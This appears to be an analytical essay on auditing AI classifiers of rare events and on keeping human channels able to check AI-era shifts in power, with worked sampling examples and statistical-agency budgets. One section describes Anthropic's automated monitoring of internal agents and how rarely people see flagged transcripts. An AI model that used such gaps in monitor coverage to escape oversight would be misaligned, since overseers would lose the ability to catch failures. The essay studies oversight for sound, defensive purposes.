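*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles AI labeling errors when it measures how much content breaks its rules. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, and the AI catches 90% of that but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is a false alarm. The measured rate would be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

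The same arithmetic applies to Claude's ratings. If Opus wrongly rated one in 2,000 non-severe conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the published figure. To rule out a false-alarm rate that high, people would have to read about 6,000 random non-severe conversations and find that Opus had rated every one correctly. The 350 ratings are too few to rule out that two thirds of the severe cases are false, but this doesn't show that they are.

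OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that at such low rates even small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand would flag about ten healthy people for every sick one.

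A better way to audit rare events is to oversample the flagged cases and then correct for the oversampling. The auditor sorts the conversations into groups by the AI's rating, reads a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) forms the groups using a model's own reported confidence. The result is valid even if the confidence scores are quite unreliable, because they only determine the groups, and sampling within each group is random.

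Here is how that could look for severe reality distortion. The group sizes come from *Who's in Charge?*, but the human readings are invented.

| Group | Conversations | People read | Judged severe | Estimated severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus rated severe | 1,140 | 400 | 300 | 855 |
| Opus rated lower | 109,093 | 1,600 | 4 | 273 |
| Haiku screened out | 1,389,164 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate of 1,128 severe cases happens to be close to Opus's count of 1,140. A quarter of Opus's severe ratings were wrong, but these false alarms nearly cancel out the misses in the second group. The audit's 4,000 readings provide a good deal of information about the first group.

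The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the group contains no severe cases. Finding none in 2,000 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as 3 in 2,000, which would add about 2,100 severe cases and bring the total to nearly three times the estimate. If the readers had found one severe case in that group, it would have represented about 695 conversations.

According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest gives each image a risk score and samples riskier images more heavily, but every image, including those with no score, has some chance of selection. Pinterest uses the score only for sampling, not as a label. People also check the AI labels on samples drawn with the same probabilities as the main ones, so the measured error rates apply to the population being studied. An auditor of conversations could likewise read more of those that Haiku narrowly screened out and fewer of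 the obvious requests for help with code.

### Why people have to read the unflagged cases

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows that skipping the unflagged cases in the bottom row can lead to serious errors. Skipping them is tempting because readers mostly find nothing there, whereas flagged cases nearly always give them something to judge.

To measure how much more remote jobs pay, Farahat used a small language model to mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but it hardly ever flagged a job that wasn't remote. Anyone who did the usual check, on a sample of the flagged postings, would therefore have judged it excellent.

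Those misses did more harm because they weren't random. The model tended to catch remote jobs when remote work was mentioned at the top of a short posting, and to miss them when it was mentioned once in a long one. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, and the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones the model caught. As a result, the raw estimate of the extra pay for remote work was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction. Farahat redrew samples of the same size 200 times, and the uncorrected margin of error never included the corrected figure.

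A tool for tracking who makes decisions in companies could fail in the same way. It might find the firms that advertise their use of AI in the first paragraph of a report and miss those that mention it only on page 90. If the missed firms were larger or had more to hide, the tool would give a wrong picture of where power was moving, and checking only the cases it flagged would not reveal the error.

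The 55% figure comes from one dataset and one fairly small model, with seven billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much a leading model would miss. Farahat also shows that when errors are random and the trait is rare, false alarms do more damage than misses, as in the Pinterest example. Which problem is worse varies by case, and an auditor can find out only by reading a few hundred items from both groups.

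### When the human label is wrong

All these methods treat the human answer as correct. If the human coders share a mistake, the correction moves the AI's figure toward it.

People also tend to overlook what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026) study it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Someone who has read 1,500 ordinary conversations in a row may well miss the one severe case that would have represented 695 others. Epping and Caplin suggest giving labelers feedback on known cases, among which positives are more common, and asking them how likely a case is to be positive instead of asking for a yes or no. An auditor can also mix flagged and unflagged cases without telling the labelers which are which.

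Readers should also not know how the result will be used. Farahat compared judgments of job postings made with and without the salary visible. When the reader could see the salary, the relationship between pay and judgments about remote work was about three times as steep. He calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive. For the same reason, someone checking Claude's ratings should rate the conversation before seeing Claude's rating.

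Sometimes the AI is right and the benchmark is wrong. Farahat first compared the model's labels with a field that employers had filled in. Of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly marked as remote, 86% were remote when someone read the text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that human labels agreed better with a language model's labels than with those of crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks. If so, a cheap crowd-coded sample could be a worse standard than the AI it was meant to check. Crowd workers may also use chatbots to do the work, as many survey participants do, in which case the audit would compare one AI with another.

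Experts don't always agree with each other. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were acceptable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. An audit of such judgments needs at least two readers for some of the cases and a written rule for settling disputes. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a three-point gap between the AI and the human sample comes from the AI or from disagreement among the human readers.

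Farahat's audit had a written rule and two readers for the postings, but one was Claude, which did the first pass. Farahat checked the results and made or reconciled every decision himself, which is probably adequate for job postings. Even so, the audit was meant to find what a language model had missed, and it relied partly on a language model to do so.

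## Where human checks stop working as analysis is automated

To draw a random sample, an auditor needs access to everything the AI classified. Anyone can collect newspaper articles or job postings, but AI companies hold many of the best records of how much work people have handed over to AI.

### Records that only the company can read

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads," AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from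 less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The direction of any bias is unclear, since a high figure makes Claude look capable but also makes Anthropic look reckless. A growing bias might explain part of the rise since February, for example if more of the work began leaving written records that the models could credit to Claude.

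Outsiders could settle much of this by having people code a sample of a few hundred tasks. But Anthropic holds the tasks, so they cannot check the 26% themselves.

The best response is to give outsiders access to internal data and staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on November 5, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

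METR's evaluators had access to information that the public didn't. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a speedup of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR got 1.9 because it included unreleased Anthropic models. That difference is well within the margin of error (1.5 to 2.8). But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration.

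Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but any AI company could make it at any time.

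Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more reason than METR to care how the results looked. But METR was there by invitation. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, reports that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

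METR's estimate doesn't confirm the 26% either, because it measures how fast the models improve, not who leads the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor figures like this one. If they drew their own random sample of tasks and published the error rate, the public would learn how reliable the index is without seeing any confidential tasks.

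Companies can also publish measures that need no AI judge, so an AI rater's opinion can't distort them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives internal figures for how well its models predict the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models score below 0.8. Outsiders can't reproduce these figures because OpenAI calculated them on its own evaluation dataset.

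### More output than people can read

Checking a sample of an AI's work can show how often it makes mistakes, but not whether it made one in the case that matters most. People used to deal with this by reading everything important. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) follows a software company where that became harder.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers took up AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to remove company-wide trends.

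Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI, most of which came gradually as developers used it more. The developers chose when to start, so the exact size is uncertain. The effect on reviewing was large:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
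| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. People still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before (0.68 × 3.1 / 0.89), but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11). The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it captured the speedup but not the changes in review.

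He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to skip human review. But their measures would miss slow damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. Human review hadn't been especially thorough before, since about half of all pull requests got a silent approval throughout. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so most other companies have probably changed less.

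Suppose one of those 196,212 changes had quietly given another firm access to customers' data. A random audit of 2,000 changes would have had about a 1% chance of including it. An auditor would be more likely to find it by reading the risky changes first, and He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Requiring a person to read anything that touches passwords or payments would help, but that rule would fail if the dangerous change looked routine, or if AI decided which changes were risky and misclassified this one.

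At Anthropic, too, human review has become what limits how fast the company can use the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The ratio is more extreme when AI agents mostly deal with software and with one another. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one transcript in one to two million.

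Those 50 cases show how bad the worst flagged behavior is, but not what the monitors missed. If people also read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong in any of the 2,600, they could rule out only failure rates above about 3/2,600, or one in 870. A rate just below that would still mean more than 50,000 bad transcripts a week. Anthropic could test the monitors by inserting known bad cases, which takes less work than reading at random, but this tests only for failures somebody has thought of.

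Human checks may also stop working in academic publishing. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a review committee can read in a cycle. Kostakos predicts that AI will eventually both write and review papers, and proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, since good prose no longer shows that anybody worked hard on the research.

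### People who have learned from the tool

A human-coded sample is a useful check only if the coders judge differently from the AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These participants' posts and their answers to a survey afterward leaned toward the assistant's side. In later experiments by some of the same researchers, most participants didn't notice the slant, and warning them about it didn't remove the effect.

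In these experiments, the researchers chose the slant and tested it over a short session. Someone who drafts everything with the same assistant for years might be affected more by its slant, or might learn to discount it.

AI assistance may also weaken the skills a checker needs. In a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people wrote essays with or without a language model while sensors recorded their brain activity. Most of those who used the model couldn't quote from their own essays afterward. When they later had to write without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, regard this as weak evidence, because the experiment was small and short and neuroscientists dispute what its brain measurements mean. Essay writing is also quite different from judging whether a document shows a person or software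 making a decision.

Experienced judges seem to think they resist AI's influence. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried adding AI-written reviews to the human reviews of submitted papers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 13.8% of survey respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. The writing experiments are a reason to treat such self-reports with caution.

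There is better evidence that reviewers could lose variety in their criticism by relying on AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Overlap, meaning the same criticism of the same part of a paper, was 20.9% between two AI reviewers and 3.4% between two human reviewers. If three human reviewers each began by asking a chatbot what was wrong with a paper, their reviews might largely repeat one another.

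Hiding the AI's answers from human coders removes its immediate influence, but not the habits they've picked up over years of using it. An auditor can partly get around this by comparing coders who use AI heavily with coders who rarely do, although the two groups will differ in other ways too. Auditors can also keep samples that people code now. In ten years it may be hard to find anyone who learned to write or classify documents without AI, and a set of labels from 2026 would let auditors check whether human judgment had drifted, though not on topics that hadn't come up by then.

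### If people stop adding to shared knowledge

Even perfect checks require knowledge to check against. In a 2026 working paper, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe how AI could reduce what people know collectively, which they call knowledge collapse. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. If an AI system gives her the answer for her patient, she has less reason to work through the case, and less is added to medical knowledge.

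Kallel and El Louadi reduce the model to a simple formula. G is the stock of general knowledge, δ the share of it that becomes outdated each period, e the average effort people make, and λ how much a unit of effort adds:

next period's G = (1 − δ)G + λe

The stock of general knowledge settles where additions equal losses, at G = λe/δ, so a lasting 20% fall in effort eventually reduces it by 20%. How far effort falls depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which people cut their effort when AI becomes 1% more accurate. If AI becomes 10% more accurate, effort falls by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.2 and by about 20% with an elasticity of 2.

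The fall in general knowledge can also reinforce itself, because a doctor who lacks that knowledge gets less out of advice about a particular patient, and because AI draws on the same shared knowledge. If effort is elastic enough, the model has two stable levels of knowledge, and a sufficiently accurate AI can push society from the higher to the lower. Society might then be better off with a less accurate AI.

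Nobody has measured this elasticity across the economy, and Acemoglu and his co-authors don't estimate it. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Doctors and lawyers have licenses and reputations to protect, so they may keep working things out for themselves, while people who only want an answer may stop at once. The prediction of collapse depends on this elasticity, which could plausibly be small.

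Their other main objection is that the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already added a lot. If AI contributes more than the human effort it displaces, the stock of general knowledge grows. They also point out that people have predicted such declines since Socrates warned that writing would ruin memory, although they accept that AI is different because it can replace reasoning itself.

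The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, where researchers can't count it. The drop therefore may not mean that programmers are thinking less.

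Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the elasticity by following teams that get AI tools at different times, much as He and colleagues did. The software company's records wouldn't be enough, because they show how much code people produced but not how much they explained to outsiders. The effort that matters for observing power is that of the interviewers, reporters and court staff who put new facts on the record. Most are paid to do this, so convenience alone is unlikely to make them stop.

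### When people disagree about the concept

Some disputes would remain even if auditors could read every document. Suppose two teams read the same 1,000 chatbot messages to find out how often the chatbot manipulates users. One team counts any message that plays on guilt or fear, and finds 30%. The other counts only messages that deceive the user, and finds 12%. An AI model classifies 20% as manipulative. Reading 100,000 messages would make all three figures more precise but would not bring them closer together. Correcting the AI's figure against a human-coded sample would move it toward the figure of whichever team coded the sample.

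The Anthropic index has a milder version of this problem, since two people could read the same Slack thread and disagree about whether an engineer was directing Claude closely or only supervising it. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged a similar difficulty in the company's earlier research on how customers use Claude. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), he called the differences between delegating a task completely and working through it with the model "subtle and emerging."

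METR and Anthropic have a more important disagreement of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and many other internal records, so limited access can't fully explain the difference. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reads Anthropic's policy as meaning that its "dramatic acceleration" threshold has been crossed too. Better measurement would narrow some of this disagreement, but people would still have to decide how much acceleration counts as dramatic.

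Researchers can make such disputes manageable by writing the definition down before they look at the data, keeping the documents, and reporting results under more than one definition. They can use an AI model to apply three definitions of manipulation to a million messages with little extra work. If the rate rose under all three, people who disagreed about how high it was could still agree that it had risen. It also helps if someone other than the company being measured writes the definition, as Epoch AI did for the scale that Anthropic uses, since the company then can't quietly change the boundary between two levels.

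### The case for watching with AI

Human channels can also miss a shift in power because they are slow. The official payroll count can take a year to correct a large error, and the journal article on the Dutch police came out more than five years after the fieldwork began. An expert quoted in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* points out that economic statistics describe what happened some months ago, while much of AI's progress in software engineering has come in the past few months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep pace. If power shifted quickly, people who relied on these channels alone might learn of it too late to respond.

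AI companies can observe changes sooner and in more detail. Clark told Axios that society needs information about what AI is doing to the world, and that Anthropic could contribute data. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) published measurements of how people had used Claude only two months earlier. It had Claude answer questions about anonymized transcripts, such as how complex each task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. Official labor statistics don't include these details. Studying 1.5 million private conversations for signs of disempowerment would also have been hard without AI, because people would have had to read them.

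The best evidence that AI notices things people miss comes from the study of reviews of *Nature*-family papers. The scientists judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct, and 93.5% to be well supported by evidence. At AAAI, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't.

People's own accounts can also be very inaccurate. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees, in informal Slack polls, estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. METR's own estimate of the company's speedup, based on benchmark scores, was about twofold.

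The formula for independent errors also supports using AI. If a human channel misses 60% of shifts and an AI tool with independent errors misses 10%, together they miss 6%. Dropping the AI tool would raise the miss rate to 60%, while dropping the human channel would raise it only to 10%. If those figures were right and the AI had no motive or bias connected with the shift, someone who could keep only one should keep the AI.

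This is a strong argument against refusing AI tools but a much weaker one for dropping human channels, because the evidence for it depends on them. The 81.8% figure comes from scientists who read the papers and judged the criticisms themselves. A panel of three AI reviewers made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made, and 49.4% of the AAAI respondents thought the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught. Data from AI companies also cover only their own customers, and the companies choose which results to publish.

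AI can therefore be very useful for finding possible shifts for people to investigate, as long as they also sample the places where it found nothing. A false lead wastes some time, but a good one may bring a reporter to a benefits office years before a statistical agency adds a survey question about the shift.

### How far people can still check each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What people can check | What they can't |
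|---|---|---|---|
| Counted facts | The share of job postings that offer remote work | Almost everything, with a random human-coded sample | Very rare cases, unless they can read a great many documents |
| Single events | An agency canceled a grant after a chatbot flagged it | The event itself, if documents or witnesses survive and somebody asks | Events that nobody thought to question |
| Contested interpretations | A chatbot manipulates its users | Whether coders applied a stated definition consistently | Which definition is right |
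| Private company data | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | How the company says it got the figure, and what outside evaluators may report | The underlying records |
| Dealings between machines | Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in a month | Cases that automated monitors pass on, and small random samples if the company allows it | Rare failures that the monitors miss |

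## What the channels cost and who can shut them down

Interviewing households, reading random samples and sitting in on police briefings all take paid work, and whoever pays for it can stop. Costs vary enormously. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had a budget of $704 million in fiscal 2025, about $2 per American, while a federal court document usually costs a few dollars at most.

### Prices and what they cover

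The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* breaks that budget down. Labor force statistics, which include the household and employer surveys, took $317 million, and price statistics took $244 million. Pay and benefits make up about 45% of the fiscal 2026 total. Across the bureau's 1,773 full-time posts, they average about $180,000 a year, or $86 an hour, which can serve as a rough rate for estimating the cost of work that has no public budget.

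| Channel or check | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Labor statistics | All of BLS, fiscal 2025 | $704 million |
| A new government survey | Asking employers every year about the training they provide | $15 million a year |
| Online polling | Reward to one member of Pew's panel, per survey | About $11 |
| Investigative reporting | Two reporters for six months | About $180,000 (estimate) |
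| Court records | One document from a federal court's online system | 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents |
| Ethnography | One researcher for 23 months | About $344,000 (estimate) |
| Human-coded sample | 1,764 documents at five minutes each | About $13,000 (estimate) |

The three estimates use BLS's average cost per person. They are probably too high for reporters and doctoral students, who tend to earn less than federal economists, but they leave out editors, lawyers and travel.

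The human-coded sample is cheap because it is small. Reading a million documents at the same speed would take about 40 working years and cost $7.2 million, more than 500 times as much as the sample. A newspaper or a university department could afford the sample but would need the company holding the documents to give it access.

Interviews become more expensive as fewer people agree to them:

cost per completed interview = cost per household approached / response rate

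Suppose it costs $60 to approach a household in person. Each completed interview then costs $69 at a response rate of 87% and $94 at 64%. The real increase is probably larger, because interviewers return to homes where nobody answers. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026) quotes Erika McEntarfer, a former BLS commissioner, who said in July that people had become more expensive to reach just as budget cuts were hitting fieldwork hardest.

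An online survey avoids the travel, so each extra answer costs little more than the reward. The $11 doesn't include recruiting Pew's panel, which still has to be done by letter first. A pollster who simulates respondents saves the reward too. But an outsider can also fake answers to an online survey for a few dollars each, so some of the money saved on interviewers has to be spent on checking who answered. AI interviewers are better in this respect because real people still supply the answers. They save the interviewer's time, but the pollster still has to pay to find participants and sometimes to seat them in a supervised room, as in the experiment by Guven and colleagues.

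Newspapers can be worth far more to a town than they earn. Gao and colleagues estimate that a newspaper closure added about $650,000 to the cost of each local bond issue. That would pay three reporters for a year even at BLS's average cost per person, with more than $100,000 left over. But the savings go to every taxpayer, including those who don't subscribe, so the newspaper can't collect them. Investigations are especially hard to finance because reporters also spend weeks on tips that come to nothing.

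Court records are cheap to read because the litigants have already paid lawyers to produce them. The court would charge at most $117 for the 39 exhibits in the humanities grants case if each were a single document, and the American Council of Learned Societies posts them for free.

Most of the work in ethnography happens away from the scene. In the first 23 months of the Dutch police study, Waardenburg spent 410 hours observing, or about ten full working weeks. Negotiating access, writing up notes and analyzing them take up much of the remaining time. A language model could shorten the analysis, but a person would still have to observe in the briefing room.

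### Keeping people who could restart a channel

A channel's annual budget shows what it costs to run but gives little idea of what it would cost to restart. *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association by Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), found that BLS went from 2,321 employees at the end of fiscal 2024 to 1,846 in July 2026, a loss of 20.5%. Over the same period its budget rose slightly, from $698 million to $708.5 million, so the budget alone would not have revealed the staff losses.

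BLS advertised dozens of jobs in the spring of 2026, but Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that most were entry-level. New recruits need experienced colleagues to teach them, and Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its 'basic mission'* (2025) quotes a report that found staff losses had weakened the statistical agencies' ability to mentor staff and modernize. Survey fieldwork is even easier to lose. Interviewers change jobs often, so a hiring freeze shrinks the field staff without anybody deciding to cut it, as former officials pointed out in Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025).

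The National Center for Education Statistics came much closer to closing. In March 2025 the government dismissed all but three of its roughly 100 staff, and by July 2026 it had 12. Of the 74 studies and data tools that the American Statistical Association tracks, 13 were fully active, 9 were running at a reduced scale, 25 had stopped and 22 had already finished. Congress appropriated $315 million for the center for fiscal 2025, but by spring 2026 the Education Department and the White House budget office had agreed to spend only $154 million of it. Some further spending may have followed in May. A government can therefore largely shut down a channel without asking the legislature to abolish it.

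Keeping a reserve of trained people would be fairly cheap. At the average cost, 50 experienced coders and interviewers would cost BLS about $9 million a year, or 1.3% of its budget. Until they were needed, they could code a random sample of the injury reports that software now handles, which would keep up their skills and measure the software's errors. The need has arisen before, when Covid arrived in 2020 and staff had to take over part of that coding. The difficulty is political, since spare capacity looks like waste in years when nothing goes wrong.

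Restoring a survey's funding can't recover all the data it missed. The administration has proposed saving $14.5 million in fiscal 2027 by suspending work on a new group for the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which interviews the same people for years as they grow up and start work. BLS could recruit another group later, but it couldn't go back and ask today's teenagers what jobs they expected to get. This is a bad time to miss a group because the best evidence of AI's effect on employment concerns young workers.

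### What the $25 estimate measures

On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired McEntarfer and claimed, without evidence, that the job figures were "rigged." Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) used the episode in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* to estimate that preserving public trust in the figures brings economic benefits of about $25 for every $1 of BLS's budget.

They start with an index of economic policy uncertainty, which tracks how often American newspapers publish articles using related terms. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the firing and 378.0 in the week after, a rise of 126.8 points. BLS had also cut its May and June job figures by 258,000 on the morning of the firing, and large revisions tend to raise the index slightly. Adjusting for that reduced the rise to 118.4 points.

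Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation the same afternoon, so Bloom and colleagues had to estimate how much of the rise the firing caused. Their first method uses Google searches, which found 400 news articles that mentioned McEntarfer and 168 that mentioned Kugler, to attribute 70.4% of the rise (400/568) to the firing. Their second method uses the 253 articles that mentioned uncertainty, of which 47, or 18.6%, also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS. They prefer the second method because it leaves room for other causes, such as trade policy, and treat the first estimate as an upper bound.

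The last step converts newspaper coverage into lost output. In earlier research, a 90-point rise in the monthly index went with a fall of 1.1% in industrial production. Bloom and colleagues apply that percentage to the whole economy and scale it down from a month to a week:

output loss = (rise in index / 90) × 1.1% × (12/52) × GDP

With 18.6% of the rise, or 22.0 points, and a GDP of $31.1 trillion, the loss is $19.3 billion. That is $27 per dollar of BLS's budget, which the study rounds to about $25.

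| Share of the rise due to the firing | How long uncertainty stayed high | Output loss | Loss per $1 of BLS's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6% | One week | $19.3 billion | $27 |
| 70.4% | One week | $73.2 billion | $104 |
| 18.6% | One month | $83.6 billion | $119 |

The result could therefore be four times larger under plausible assumptions. It could also be much smaller. Industrial production usually swings more than the economy as a whole, so using it in place of GDP probably overstates the loss. A front-page story about the firing could raise the index even if no company changed its plans. Some of the lost output may only have been delayed, although Bloom and colleagues argue that companies sometimes abandon a delayed training program or research project.

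People have already misread the estimate as a return on spending. Morris, in *You need to know about these changes to the federal statistical system*, writes that every dollar the government spends on collecting data at BLS returns $25. But Bloom and colleagues took the loss from one firing that damaged public trust and divided it by the whole BLS budget. They didn't compare years in which BLS had more money with years in which it had less. If BLS had cost twice as much that year, the same calculation would have given $13.50 per dollar, though the firing would have done the same damage. Finding the return on an extra dollar would require measuring how much more accurate the figures become when BLS spends it, and what that accuracy is worth.

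The estimate also covers only trust. If an official falsified the job figures and nobody found out, the uncertainty index wouldn't move, and this method would put the damage at zero. So the $25 is a reasonable argument that politicians shouldn't attack statisticians without evidence, but it is little help in judging the value of BLS as a check on power. Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, has a stake in the agency's reputation, though the calculation is easy to follow and anyone can change its assumptions.

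### The bureau after the firing

McEntarfer was in the second year of a fixed four-year term. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and BLS critic, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, ran the agency in the meantime. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto 51 to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. Matsumoto is an inflation expert who joined BLS in 2015 and was working at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump picked him. Groshen told Mutikani that Matsumoto was the kind of commissioner BLS used to have.

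Matsumoto took over an agency short of managers. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (American Statistical Association, 2025) reports that 13 of its 36 leadership posts were vacant in December 2025, including three of the five in the office responsible for employment and unemployment figures. In July 2026, 12 were still vacant, one of which he has since filled.

Former officials who watch the figures had seen no sign of manipulation by May 2026. Groshen told Straight Arrow News that a group of former staff and experienced users was checking the data closely and talking to people still at BLS. Kathy Utgoff, who ran BLS under George W. Bush, also trusted the data. They said that the commissioner doesn't collect or process the data, and that the career staff who do would protest or resign if anyone tampered with it.

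Nothing since then has contradicted them. In August Mutikani reported that there was still no evidence of manipulation. BLS had published job losses in some months and, hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's firing. The New Republic's *Don’t Knock Kevin Warsh if the Fed Doesn’t Raise Interest Rates* (2026) treated a surprising jump in August's job growth as a probable fluke, and Mint's columnist rejected talk of a conspiracy after the October figures again beat every forecast. The columnists were giving opinions and hadn't audited anything. The job losses and downward revisions are stronger evidence against manipulation, because a government that controlled the numbers would have had reason to improve them.

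Budget cuts make a channel less accurate, though, which could make future tampering harder to notice. According to Mint, the 90% confidence interval for monthly job growth is now around 122,000, and about half of the changes reported in 2026 were too small to distinguish from zero. If someone added 50,000 fake jobs to one month's figure, outsiders would have trouble telling them from ordinary noise until the tax records arrived.

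### When the government pays for the evidence

Most of the danger described so far comes from AI tools, but a government pays for the statistics that could show its own power growing, and it employs the judges and court clerks. If officials used AI to reduce their dependence on citizens, they would also control the budget of the agency that could measure the change. The non-AI channels might then fail when people most needed them, and the public might trust them more because no AI was involved. This is a serious objection to the whole proposal, even though BLS's figures seem honest today.

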